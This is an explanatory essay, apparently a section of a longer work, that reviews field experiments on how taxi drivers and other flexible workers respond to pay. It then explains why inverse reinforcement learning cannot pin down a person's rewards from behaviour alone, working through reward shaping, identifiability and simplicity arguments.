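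The estimates of the income effect also differ less than the conclusions do. Thakral and Tô converted Farber's results to their own measure, the effect of 10 percent more income on the chance of stopping at 8.5 hours. Their own estimate is an increase of 3 percent, which lies between the 9 percent for day shifts and the 0.7 percent for night shifts implied by Farber's published 2015 results. The 2005 trip sheets gave 1.2 percent, with a confidence interval from −2.0 to 4.4, so Farber's original null result was compatible with an effect as large as theirs.

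Farber takes the weak effect of income as evidence that targets are unimportant. Thakral and Tô reply that a lagging target would also make the effect of the day's total weak, because the target would already have adjusted to most of the early earnings. The effect of the total is consistent with both readings, so Thakral and Tô's case depends on when in the day the money was earned.

They also question the elasticities. If pay rises late at night, drivers who work longer will have higher average pay, even if pay has no influence on when they stop. Thakral and Tô estimated night-shift elasticities separately for weekdays and weekends, using drivers who worked both, and got 0.28 for one and 1.28 for the other. (The appendix is inconsistent about which is which.) It seems unlikely that the same people care that much more about money on some nights than on others, so a large positive elasticity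 may partly reflect how pay changes over the night.

### Other reasons to stop after a good hour

A busy hour may pay well and also tire the driver. Thakral and Tô argue that this fatigue should matter more as the shift goes on, but they found similar effects from 5.5 to 11 hours. This only partly rules out fatigue, because tiredness that wears off after a short rest would also make the latest hour matter most.

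Thakral and Tô's better evidence comes from traffic. Using only trips within Manhattan, they predicted a driver's earnings in each hour from the speed of other cabs that had picked up passengers in the same neighborhood and quarter hour. Faster traffic raises earnings without more effort. Higher earnings in the latest hour still raised the chance of stopping, although the estimates were noisier. But traffic may be light because few people are out, so drivers may stop after a fast hour because they expect fewer passengers. Speed and demand did move in opposite directions in Farber's rain data, where streets were slower and cabs busier. Thakral and Tô control for rain and time of day, but not for everything else that affects both speed and demand.

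A shortage of cash is a less plausible explanation, because drivers who appeared to own their cabs responded more strongly to income than others did, and a medallion cost about $967,000 on average in 2013. Changing the definition of a break by 15 minutes in either direction made little difference. The response was, if anything, stronger among experienced drivers, which is surprising if stopping after a good hour is a mistake that drivers learn to avoid. It would make more sense if experienced drivers knew better which trips leave them in a bad place to find the next passenger.

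Location is the most serious rival explanation. Thakral and Tô note that market-wide earnings are positively correlated from one hour to the next, so a good hour should encourage drivers to continue. But the market average again obscures differences between individual drivers. For example, a driver who takes a well-paid trip out of Manhattan usually has a poor hour afterward.

Thakral and Tô's own estimates show that location accounts for more than a third of the apparent effect of the latest hour's income. When they controlled for neighborhood, the increase in the chance of stopping from an extra $26 in the eighth hour fell from 16.5 percent to 10.2 percent, while the effect of seventh-hour income hardly changed. Better controls might shrink the rest, since a driver's prospects in one neighborhood can differ a lot between 3 p.m. and midnight. But the latest hour's income still mattered when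 they used only trips within Manhattan, which rules out long trips to the other boroughs as the explanation.

Buchholz and colleagues first reproduced the result almost exactly, using 2012 records of trips that ended between 8 hours and 8 hours 40 minutes into a shift. In this sample, 10 percent more income in the eighth hour raised the chance of stopping by 10.6 percent. When they kept only trips that ended in the first ten minutes of that window, to avoid a possible mechanical effect, the figure fell to 1.1 percent and was no longer significant. The effect of seventh-hour income stayed at about 11 percent. These results fit poorly with Thakral and Tô's account, because a gradually adjusting target predicts the largest effect for the latest hour.

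Buchholz and colleagues found a link between late quitting and trips to areas with poor prospects, but it isn't conclusive. Their regression already controls for the neighborhood where the latest trip ended, so it mostly compares drivers in the same place. The neighborhood's average prospects can't explain why one of these drivers stops and another continues. Differences by time of day might, but they don't show how much of the effect those differences account for.

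### What a larger sample can settle

With 584 shifts, Farber could not have reliably detected a difference of four percentage points in the chance of stopping. Using the full records, Thakral and Tô detected one of about 0.4 points. The full records also make it very unlikely that many New York drivers worked to a strict, fixed daily target.

But a larger sample reduces only sampling error. Buchholz and colleagues got an elasticity of −0.680 from the 1997 specification and +0.516 from the 2015 specification, using the same 786,808 shifts, with standard errors of only 0.014 and 0.010. Doubling the number of shifts would cut those standard errors by about 30 percent but leave the gap of 1.2 between the estimates unchanged. In Thakral and Tô's simulations, more trips would only have made the older models' estimates of a nonexistent income effect more precise.

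To separate a lagging target from poor prospects, an analyst would need to compare two drivers who finish a trip on the same corner at the same time, one of whom has just received extra money unrelated to the trip. Ordinary fares rarely allow this comparison, because they depend on the passenger's destination. An unusually generous tip comes closer, but the records include only tips paid by card.

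## Using random changes in pay

An experimenter can isolate the effect of pay on hours by changing pay at random. Suppose the cab's owner flips a coin each morning and, on heads, adds 25 percent to every fare that day. Over many days, the weather, passengers and driver fatigue will be much the same on bonus days as on ordinary days, so a lasting difference in hours must come from the bonus. The analyst also knows the size of the bonus without dividing income by hours, which avoids division bias.

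On a $20 day, a driver who always stops at $150 would go home after 6 hours with the bonus instead of 7.5. The loss-averse driver from the first example would work longer with the bonus. This driver reaches $150 after 6 hours at $25 an hour, but another hour's effort costs only about $18.40, so the shift lasts 8.75 hours. With a 5 percent bonus, both drivers would stop at $150 after about 7.1 hours. A large raise can therefore hide loss aversion. Drivers' responses to a small raise can reveal a target, but not whether stopping there is a preference or an error.

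Like a well-paid day, a bonus both brings the driver closer to any target and makes the next hour worth more. A random gift or loss of money changes only the distance to the target. (Inverse reinforcement learning has a related technique, which is to observe one person in several environments.)

### Lost bookings and windfalls

In Singapore, passengers who book a taxi sometimes cancel or fail to turn up. Duong, Chu and Yao (2023), in *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows*, treat these events as small chance losses of income. Such a loss gives a driver with no income target no reason to work later, since it doesn't change what the next hour pays. Yet drivers worked longer and earned more per hour after a cancellation or no-show. They took shorter breaks, accepted more jobs, drove faster and went to busier places. Those with flexible schedules tended to extend their shifts,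 while those who could more easily raise their hourly earnings tended to do that instead.

The effect on ending a shift was strongest when the driver's income was close to the average for a shift, and insignificant when income was far above or below it. This fits a target near usual earnings. The insignificant effect at low incomes would be expected even without a target, because a driver two hours into a shift will carry on regardless. But neither that nor the rest a driver gets while waiting for a passenger who never comes explains why the effect is also insignificant at high incomes. The effect also faded quickly after the first hour, which is consistent with the lagging target that Thakral and Tô proposed for New York.

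Cancellations are not completely random. A driver stuck in traffic may lose a booking by arriving late, and the same traffic may affect the rest of the shift. Duong and colleagues controlled for market supply and demand and for the time the driver had already lost, which should remove much of this problem.

In *Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply*, Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a gain instead by having a buyer substantially overpay vendors one morning at an open-air market in India. A vendor with a daily income target should have gone home early, but they report that the windfall did not affect hours. The two results conflict if vendors and drivers count all money toward the day's target, but they are compatible if vendors treat a lucky overpayment as separate from the day's earnings while drivers have already counted on a booked fare.

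### Changing what people expect to earn

Neither study controlled the target. Abeler, Falk and colleagues tried to do so in *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2009), with 180 students at the University of Bonn. The students counted zeros in tables of 150 digits, for 20 cents a table, and could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Before starting, each student chose one of two sealed envelopes. One held a card promising whatever the student earned by counting, and the other held a card promising a fixed sum, which was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60.

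Counting another table raised a student's expected pay by 10 cents whichever sum was in the envelope. Under a standard model that treats money and effort separately, the fixed sum should therefore make no difference. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model it does, because students compare what they get with what the other envelope would have paid. The value of another table becomes

- 10 + 5η(λ − 1) cents while earnings are below the fixed sum
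- 10 − 5η(λ − 1) cents once they are above it

With η at 1 and λ at 2, another table is worth 15 cents until earnings reach the fixed sum, and 5 cents after that. A student who finds another table worth doing for 15 cents but not for 5 will stop exactly at the fixed sum.

On average, students with the €3 envelope stopped at €7.37, while those with the €7 envelope worked about six minutes longer and stopped at €9.22. In the €3 group, 15 percent stopped at exactly €3, compared with 1.7 percent of the €7 group. In the €7 group, 16.7 percent stopped at exactly €7, compared with 3.3 percent of the €3 group.

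The instructions mentioned these sums often, so students might have stopped there just because they had been reminded of them. In a third group of 60, students received either their earnings or their earnings plus €3, depending on the envelope, and the rate per table was halved to keep the incentive the same. The instructions mentioned €3 just as often, but stopping at €3 no longer made the two envelopes pay the same, and only 3.3 percent of the group stopped there.

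This is strong evidence that expectations can affect when people stop, although most students did not stop at the fixed sum. It is weaker evidence about why. Many of those who stopped there wrote that they feared losing their earnings or wanted to make sure of the amount. They may have disliked the prospect of disappointment, or they may have followed a simple rule of stopping when the envelope no longer mattered. Randomizing the sum does not distinguish these explanations, but asking the students to reconsider their choice might help.

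### A month of higher commission

Fehr and Goette (2007), in *Do Workers Work More if Wages Are High?*, changed the rate of pay at a bicycle messenger firm in Zurich, where messengers earned only a share of the revenue from their deliveries. Messengers chose how many five-hour shifts to work and how hard to work during each shift. According to the working paper, *Do Workers Work More When Wages Are High?* (2004), the firm employed 50 to 60 messengers a month. Fehr and Goette randomly divided the participants into two groups and raised the revenue share by 25 percent for four weeks, in September 2000 for one group and in November for the other. Everyone knew the dates and the size of the raise in advance.

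The elasticity was about 0.8 for the number of shifts and −0.3 for revenue per shift. At those elasticities, a 25 percent raise leads to about 20 percent more shifts and 7.5 percent less revenue in each, or 11 percent more revenue overall. A messenger who wanted to take home the same amount from every shift would have let revenue per shift fall by 20 percent. These messengers took home about 16 percent more per shift, so if they had daily targets, they didn't stick to them strictly.

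Loss aversion can explain both changes. A higher share makes it worth working on more days, but messengers also reach their daily target sooner, after which each delivery matters less to them. Revenue per shift may also fall because messengers who work more shifts are more tired. The drop remained after controlling for fatigue, but Fehr and Goette still concluded that the results could also fit a standard model extended to let work in one period affect the next.

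To decide between the two, they measured each messenger's loss aversion separately, by offering the messengers lotteries. Only messengers who were loss-averse about lotteries significantly reduced their effort, and the more loss-averse they were, the more they reduced it. Loss aversion did not predict how many extra shifts messengers worked. The taxi studies had no such measure, so this is better evidence that the drop came from loss aversion. It is not proof, because loss aversion was not randomly assigned, and people who turn down lotteries may differ in other ways.

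The messengers' result is hard to explain, though, if a worker's target is what they expect to earn. That target should have risen when the firm announced the raise, so nobody should have reduced their effort. A target based on what workers usually earn in a shift would fit better.

### Street-paper sellers in Stockholm

Ekman and colleagues tested a similar raise on people with much less money. The sellers of the magazine *Situation Sthlm* are mostly homeless or precariously housed. They buy each copy for 40 kronor, sell it for 80 and choose their own hours. In September 2024, a staff member flipped a coin in front of each of 109 sellers. The 56 who got heads received an extra 10 kronor for every copy of the October issue they sold through Swish, a mobile payment system used for about 80 percent of sales. The other 53 were promised the same bonus for the November issue.

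| October issue | Average without the bonus | Estimated effect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies sold | 110.7 | +23.3 | +21% |
| Hours | 27.1 | +11.0 | +41% |
| Days with a Swish sale | 10.7 | +2.6 | +24% |

Sellers aiming for a fixed monthly income would have sold 20 percent fewer copies if all their customers had used Swish. They sold more, which is good evidence against a fixed monthly target.

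Testing for a daily target requires comparing sales per active day, because sellers could stop early each day and still sell more in total by working extra days, as the messengers did. Dividing average sales by average active days gives about 10.4 copies a day without the bonus and 10.1 with it. Allowing for cash sales, a seller with a strict daily target would have sold about 17 percent fewer copies a day with the bonus. Strict daily targets therefore look unlikely too, but sellers could still have had looser ones, especially since a 25 percent bonus is large enough to keep a loss-averse worker selling after reaching a target.

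The size of the effect is uncertain. One seller sold far more than anyone else, and leaving that person out halves the estimate to 11.75 copies, which is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14). The coin flips also, by chance, put sellers who had been less active in the bonus group, so the result depends on adjusting for past sales. With no adjustment, or with every available control, the estimate is smaller and less precise. The hours figure is weaker still because it measures the time between a seller's first and last Swish payments each day, so a seller who asked more customers to use Swish would appear to work longer.

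Sellers waiting for the November bonus might have saved their effort for it, which would exaggerate the October effect. Ekman and colleagues found no sign of this in several checks, including how many copies the waiting sellers bought from the office. But when those sellers got the bonus, the estimated effect was only 5.5 copies, compared with 21.4 for the October group in the same analysis, though the difference is not statistically significant. The office also announced a permanent rise in commission halfway through November, but the effect was already small before that.

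The bonus might also have worked by giving sellers cash to buy more stock. A seller with 100 kronor can buy only two copies and then has to wait about 45 minutes to collect Swish payments. If the bonus had mainly eased this shortage of cash, sellers would have bought more copies at a time. Instead they made more trips to the office and bought about the same number each time, though the smallest sellers may be an exception.

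### What the same sellers' old records suggested

In these sellers' records from before the trial, the usual taxi regression gives an elasticity of −1.04. Much of that comes from how the records measure hours. If a seller stands outside a station all afternoon and makes only two sales, ten minutes apart, the records show ten minutes of work at 480 kronor an hour. On days with more than ten sales, when the time between the first and last payments is a better measure of the working day, the elasticity was −0.74. With weather as an instrument, it was between −0.2 and −0.4 and not distinguishable from zero, but weather predicted pay only weakly and also affects whether sellers want to stand outside.

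None of this shows that the 1997 taxi estimates had the same cause. A cab's trip sheet usually lists many fares, so the first and last fares indicate when the shift started and ended much more accurately than two magazine sales do.

In a survey after the trial, 32 of 62 sellers said they had an earnings target, but only 7 of those 32 said they would stop if they reached it early. The bonus raised sales by 29.6 copies among sellers with a target and by 7.0 among those without, the reverse of what income targeting predicts. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the comparison is rough. Still, having a target does not seem to mean that a seller goes home on reaching it.

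### An experiment and an ordinary week

People who work more when an experimenter raises their pay may not do so when their pay changes in everyday work. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, compared the two responses in the same people. They recruited 1,632 workers in Great Britain on Prolific, a website where people take part in research studies for pay. The workers reported what they had earned in a recent week and what they had expected to earn, and most then did a paid task.

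Workers had to find a particular emoji in a grid. Each grid was larger than the last but paid the same, and workers could quit a round at any time. One of the three rounds paid at a rate that would give the worker, in five minutes, what they had said they would like to earn in that time. Of the other two, one paid 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent more and one paid 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent less, in random order. The screen showed the rate throughout.

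| Elasticity of time worked | Experiment | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| To expected pay | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| To unexpected changes in pay | 1.15 | 0.29 to 0.40 |

The two figures for the ordinary week use pay per hour and pay per study. Division bias made the uncorrected estimate for unexpected changes in hourly pay −0.51. Adamo and Cantarella corrected for this bias with an instrument that divides a worker's earnings by the hours when, according to their phone, they were not on social media.

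In the experiment, workers responded about twice as strongly to a rate below their expectation (an elasticity of 1.50) as to one above it (0.75). Adamo and Cantarella interpret this as loss aversion, but it is aversion to a low rate of pay, which has the opposite effect from an income target. A driver who hates to fall short of $150 works longer when pay drops, whereas these workers cut their time by about 15 percent when pay fell by 10 percent. In the ordinary week, they responded no more strongly to losses than to gains.

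### Whether workers noticed the change

Adamo and Cantarella think many workers did not notice when a week paid unusually well or badly. They compared the earnings each worker remembered with the platform's figure. For workers who remembered exactly, the elasticity to unexpected changes in pay in the ordinary week was 0.89 to 1.00, close to the elasticity in the experiment. For a worker whose memory was off by a factor of two, it would be about 0.7. The accuracy of workers' memories made no difference in the experiment, where the rate was on the screen.

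This is plausible, and it would matter for taxi drivers, who learn what a day pays only as they work. But the researchers did not vary attention at random, and they acknowledge that people who track their earnings may differ in other ways. Copying errors are another possible explanation, since they would lower the estimated elasticity without any inattention. Workers copied the platform's figures themselves, and someone who copied the wrong week would seem to have both a bad memory and a change in pay that never happened.

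The close match with the experiment may be partly a coincidence as well, because the experimental elasticity depends on how much longer each grid takes than the one before. The ninth grid takes 55 seconds and the tenth 62. Suppose a worker puts a constant value on time and finds the ninth grid only just worth doing. A 13 percent raise makes the tenth worthwhile too and increases total working time by 21 percent, an elasticity of about 1.6.

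Workers who said they set themselves a weekly target for earnings, hours or number of studies mostly responded to pay like everyone else. For unexpected changes in pay per study, the elasticity was about 0.53 among workers with an earnings target and 0.29 among the rest. This difference is not statistically significant, and income targeting would make the elasticity lower among workers with an earnings target. The only significant difference was that workers with an earnings target responded less to expected hourly pay (0.41 against 0.99). With twelve such comparisons, one significant difference could easily be due to chance.

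Workers with an earnings target also worked more hours at a given rate of pay. Perhaps hard workers are more likely to set targets, or perhaps a target keeps workers from giving up early, as it did for the driver with the self-imposed $150 rule.

### Which disagreements the designs explain

| Study | Foreseen? | How long it lasted | What the researchers measured | Could work move between days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
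| Duong and colleagues | No | One lost booking | End of shift, earnings per hour | Not measured |
| Abeler and colleagues | Yes | Up to an hour | Earnings and time at stopping | No |
| Fehr and Goette | Yes | Four weeks | Shifts, revenue per shift | Yes |
| Ekman and colleagues | Yes | Five weeks | Copies sold, approximate hours and days | Yes |
| Adamo and Cantarella, experiment | No | One round | Time in the round | No, only between rounds |
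| Adamo and Cantarella, ordinary week | No | A week | Reported hours | Within the week |

The 1997 taxi results are compatible with Oettinger's study of stadium vendors because workers can move work between days. The messenger working paper points out that the same loss-averse person could be more likely to turn up on well-paid days and also quit early on them. Records of completed shifts would show only the early quitting, and attendance records would show only the higher turnout.

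The Singapore and Stockholm results are also compatible, because a bonus makes every further sale worth more, while a lost booking does not. The better pay can outweigh the effect of an income target, as it may have done on New York's well-paid days.

How long a pay change lasts may also affect the response. When Andersen and colleagues paid the Indian vendors extra for two days, the vendors worked longer only on the second day. A one-day experiment would have suggested that pay made no difference. In Stockholm the estimated effect was also smallest in the first week, but the weekly figures are too noisy to show a real delay.

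Measuring effort as well as hours matters when workers can't adjust one of them. A messenger's shift lasts five hours, so a messenger who has earned enough slows down, while a taxi driver can go home. A study of messengers' hours alone would have missed the drop in effort. In Stockholm, hours seemed to rise more than sales, which might also mean less effort per hour, but the estimate of the difference is too imprecise to tell.

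Whether people foresaw the change in pay explains less than Kőszegi and Rabin's theory would suggest. The messengers put in less effort per shift even though they had weeks of notice, and the Prolific workers worked longer when a round unexpectedly paid well. None of these differences explains why the 1997 and 2015 taxi estimates have opposite signs, which they do even when estimated from the same trips.

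In the experiment closest to the taxi trade, the economists Joshua Angrist, Sydnee Caldwell and Jonathan Hall randomly varied the commission that Uber drivers paid. Ekman and colleagues report that the drivers worked more when they kept more of each fare. The same drivers were reluctant to pay a fixed fee to keep more of their fares, even when doing so would have earned them more. Angrist's group attributed this reluctance to loss aversion over the fee rather than to an income target.

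## What inverse reinforcement learning can recover from behavior

A randomized raise can show how much more people work for higher hourly pay. To infer what those people value, an observer also needs a model of how values lead to choices. The economists who model drivers' planning and the computer scientists who work on inverse reinforcement learning use almost the same model.

In the version that Rawat and Rust set out, a driver is in some state s, such as "eight hours in, $160 earned, in Queens", and takes an action a, such as driving on. The action brings an immediate reward r(s, a) and leads to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). Its total value is

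Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of being in the new state and β, the discount factor, is the weight on the next step relative to this one. The driver takes each action with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

where the sum runs over the available actions and σ is the scale of the randomness. This softmax rule describes the noisily rational planner, and Buchholz and colleagues used it for New York drivers' decisions to quit.

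The two fields use formulas of the same form for the choice probabilities, but they interpret the randomness differently. In the economists' version, drivers always take their best action, but their choices look random because they know things the observer doesn't, such as that their back hurts. In maximum-entropy IRL, the driver gets a bonus for randomizing, although Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people would care how random their own behavior is. An earlier Bayesian version of IRL treats the randomness as error. An assistant that accepted the economists' interpretation would let a driver finish unusually early, while one that accepted the Bayesian interpretation would try to prevent it.

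Taking logs turns those probabilities into differences in value:

σ ln[π(a|s) ÷ π(a′|s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

If σ is $14.65, the 13.2 percent chance of going home after 8.5 hours means that driving on was worth 14.65 × ln(0.868/0.132), or about $28, more than quitting. The probabilities determine only this difference, not the value of either action or how much of the $28 comes from the next fare and how much from everything after it.

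Brian Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on taxi drivers in 2008, using their routes through Pittsburgh rather than their working hours. Rawat and Rust report that the fitted model predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths in a held-out sample. This is good evidence that the model predicts routes well, but other reward functions would have produced the same predictions.

### Many rewards for one planner

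Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward function is ambiguous even if the observer knows the planner exactly, including σ, β and the driver's beliefs about what happens next. In the model that Buchholz and colleagues fitted, the bands and locations make 1,200 states with two actions in each, so an unrestricted reward function has 2,400 numbers. The policy supplies only 1,200, because the chance of driving on is one minus the chance of quitting. That leaves one free number per state. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of values for being in each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy.

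The rewards that fit are related by a formula called reward shaping:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

where h can be any function of the state.

A driver in Manhattan might value a fare at $3 more than waiting, after allowing for effort. Half of the fares end in Queens, and from there the driver either returns empty or goes home. If we ignore discounting and set h to −$10 in Queens and zero elsewhere, the new reward function makes each fare accepted in Manhattan worth $5 less on average and leaving Queens worth $10 more. The two changes cancel on average, so the driver accepts fares just as often as before. An observer could describe this driver either as indifferent to Queens or as someone who dislikes taking fares and is relieved to leave Queens.

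Setting h equal to V gives an even less informative reward function, σ ln π(a|s), which is σ times the log of the choice probability. After 8.5 hours, quitting would have a reward of −2.02σ and driving on −0.14σ. These rewards fit the observed choices perfectly and give the future a value of zero, but they have no terms for money, hours or effort. An analyst who used them to predict the effect of higher fares would conclude that drivers in any given state would quit exactly as often as before. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods make a similar tacit assumption that the person doesn't look ahead.

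The ambiguity does not matter for comparing policies when the environment and discount factor stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, under these conditions, every reward function in this family gives the same difference in value between any two policies. If the softmax planner were the correct model, an assistant could therefore compare two schedules under today's fares using only the log-probabilities.

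It matters when the environment changes. Suppose a bridge closure means that the next passenger will certainly stay in Manhattan, and that everything goes back to normal afterward. The driver who is indifferent to Queens still gains $3 by accepting the fare. The driver who dreads fares bears the $5 cost with no prospect of relief, and so loses $2. With σ at $10, the first accepts 57 percent of the time and the second 45 percent. (If the $10 cost came from arriving in Queens instead of from accepting fares, it would vanish along with the trips. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and others that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.)

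Rawat and Rust describe a more severe failure from robotics. Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to imitate demonstrations, using a method whose implied reward depended on how the robot's body moved during training. When they disabled two of its legs, the robot failed completely. With a reward function designed to carry over to new conditions, the robot developed a new way of crawling.

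Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In a study of serialized fiction that Rawat and Rust discuss, for example, the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story at zero. For a taxi driver, this would mean setting the reward for going home at zero everywhere, which rules out the possibility that the driver finds going home more rewarding when leaving Queens.

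But the reward the observer fixes may be wrong. Suppose the garage is in Queens, so that finishing a shift there saves the driver a trip worth $10. An observer who sets the reward for going home at zero will still fit the driver's choices perfectly but conclude that each fare accepted in Manhattan brings an extra $5 of enjoyment and that driving back from Queens costs an extra $10. If the garage then moved to Manhattan, the observer's predictions would be wrong.

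### Unknown beliefs and discounting

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows what the driver expects. In reality, the observer doesn't know this, and different expectations can produce the same behavior. A driver who expects to earn $12 in the next hour but would need $15 to make the effort worthwhile behaves like one who expects $18 but would need $21, because both fall $3 short. With 1,200 states, an unrestricted description of what a driver expects to follow from continuing to drive could introduce as many as 1.4 million more unknown numbers.

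Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. When the reward is known, they can sometimes infer beliefs instead of assuming them. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who presumably serve in order to win the game. Researchers assumed this goal and restricted the form the beliefs could take, which let them estimate what servers believed about their chances after different serves. Researchers can't do the same with taxi drivers when the drivers' goals are what they are trying to infer.

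Discounting causes a similar problem. Suppose a driver goes home after five hours and gives up $50 that would have gone toward next week's rent. The driver may value resting at only $30 but count next week's money at half its value, so the $50 counts as $25. Or the driver may count the money in full and value resting at $55. The assistant might help the impatient driver keep going, but it should let the tired one go home.

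The assumed discounting also determines which reward functions an observer can tell apart. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) constructs pairs of reward functions that produce the same behavior under one way of discounting and different behavior under another. An observer who gets the discounting wrong may therefore also misjudge what can be learned from the data.

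### The same person in two environments

Watching the driver during the bridge closure would help, because the two descriptions predict different choices then. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if an observer sees softmax behavior under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two sufficiently different discount factors, at most one reward function fits both, apart from a constant added to every reward. The observer must know the discount factors and how actions lead to new states in each environment.

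How much this helps depends on how different the environments are, as Cao and colleagues note. By the same rule of thumb as for the 1999 trip sheets, an observer needs about 130 decisions to tell 57 percent from 45 percent. If, instead of a closure, the share of fares going to Queens fell from 50 to 45 percent, the two predictions would differ by only about one percentage point, and the observer would need about 12,500 decisions.

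An observer who can choose the environments may need only a few. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a procedure in which the number needed grows only logarithmically with the problem's size and the required precision. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for learning a reward function from two or three people who share it. A shared reward function would be a strong assumption for New York drivers, whose estimated elasticities differ widely.

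Even one driver's reward function may not stay the same across environments. A randomized bonus creates a new environment because it changes how quickly income accumulates. But if Kőszegi and Rabin are right that people compare earnings with what they expected, announcing a bonus also changes the driver's income target. The reward function then changes along with the environment, unless the observer treats the driver's expectations as part of the state.

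The theorem also provides a test, because if no reward function fits both environments, something in the model is wrong. But a driver who follows a mechanical rule can pass this test. Suppose the driver follows the $150 rule 99 percent of the time, whatever the fares. The rule is the same in both environments, so σ ln π(a|s) fits both, and by the theorem it is the only reward function that does, up to a constant. The observer would wrongly conclude that following the rule is worth much more to the driver than breaking it (4.6σ more), and the second environment would not reveal the mistake.

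### An unknown planner

The observer went wrong by assuming a noisily rational planner. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what the observer can infer without assuming anything about the planner. They otherwise make the task as easy as possible by supposing that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. Even then, they show that any reward function fits any policy.

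Observed behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function. To prove this, let π be the observed policy, and define a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Every reward function then produces the observed behavior when paired with that planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

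They also consider an assistant that has to act without knowing the person's true rewards. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns the person than the best available policy would. In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that for every policy, some reward function makes that policy's regret at least half the maximum possible regret.

This follows from comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. The assistant's regret under R is the gap in value between its policy and the best one. Its regret under −R is the gap between its policy and the worst policy for R, which is the best for −R. The two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more.

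Suppose the assistant can either keep or exchange the driver's shifts, and the wrong choice has a regret of 2. Flipping a coin limits its expected regret to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. This bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a reward function that gives the assistant high regret is likely.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a similar result for data in which people choose between two options. In its model, a choice can depend on how much attention a person pays to the difference in reward and on which option is the default. Suppose a driver keeps the current schedule over the exchanged one 80 percent of the time, so the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. If the exchanged schedule is better by 1 unit and the driver pays full attention, a default effect of 2.39 in favor of the current schedule explains the choices. Any other reward difference fits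 the same choices with a different default effect, and more data of the same kind would not help. If the observer can assume that defaults have no effect, they can tell from the choices which schedule the driver prefers, but not by how much.

### Planners and rewards for the $150 driver

Each row below pairs a planner with a reward function, and all six pairs produce the driver's behavior on the $15 Monday and the $20 Tuesday. The last column gives the schedule that would best satisfy the reward function.

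| Planner | Reward function | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at $150 whatever the rewards | Income minus effort | Exchange the shifts |
| Maximizes each day's reward | Income minus effort, with a bend at $150 | Leave the shifts alone |
| Follows the observed policy whatever the rewards | Zero for everything | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the observed policy, 0 otherwise | Leave the shifts alone |
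| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the observed policy, 0 otherwise | Anything but what the driver does now |
| Minimizes each day's reward | Effort minus income, with the same bend | Arrange long hours for little money |

The rule-follower and the loss-averse driver at the top are ordinary hypotheses, and observing the driver on a day that pays $40 an hour could distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three pairs degenerate. An observer can build them from any policy, including what the driver does on $40 days, so no observation can count against them. The reward of 1 point for following the policy is similar to the log-probability reward, since both copy the behavior into the reward function.

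Pairs that produce the same policy are equally good for predicting it. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares this to physics, where two theories that always predict the same thing are interchangeable in practice. An assistant can't treat the pairs as interchangeable, because they call for different schedules. *preferences as an instinctive stance* draws a related distinction between attributing goals to people to predict them and doing so to satisfy them.

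### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, and this can work in IRL when the planner is known. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, assume a softmax planner whose rewards may change over time, and look for the reward function that changes least often. They prove that their algorithm finds a solution with the fewest possible changes. For a taxi driver, this method would favor a reward function in which the driver's dislike of working changes once, perhaps after the eighth hour, over one in which it changes every hour.

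Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity fails when the planner is unknown. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both, and reason as follows:

1. Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces the policy. The policy therefore needs a program hardly longer than the simplest compatible pair does.
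2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by adding a reward function that is always zero.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be.
4. Reversing the sign of the rewards and having the planner minimize instead of maximize adds little or nothing. "Maximize income minus effort" is no shorter than "minimize effort minus income".

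If we chose between explanations by simplicity, we would pick the table's driver for whom nothing matters over the rule-follower. Their planners do the same thing on the two days, and a reward function that is always zero is easier to write down than income minus effort.

Taking running time into account doesn't fix the method. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy. Their argument for the other two degenerate pairs also assumes that planners can read a reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but they expect other odd pairs to take their place. For example, a pair might describe a driver who ignores rewards on weekdays and values following the policy on weekends.

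### What is proved and what is conjectured

The results about simplicity depend on the programming language. The length of a program can differ between two languages by any fixed amount, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a language built for the purpose, the correct pair could be written as a single symbol. They therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that turn one pair into another can be written in at most c symbols, where c is small. How to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

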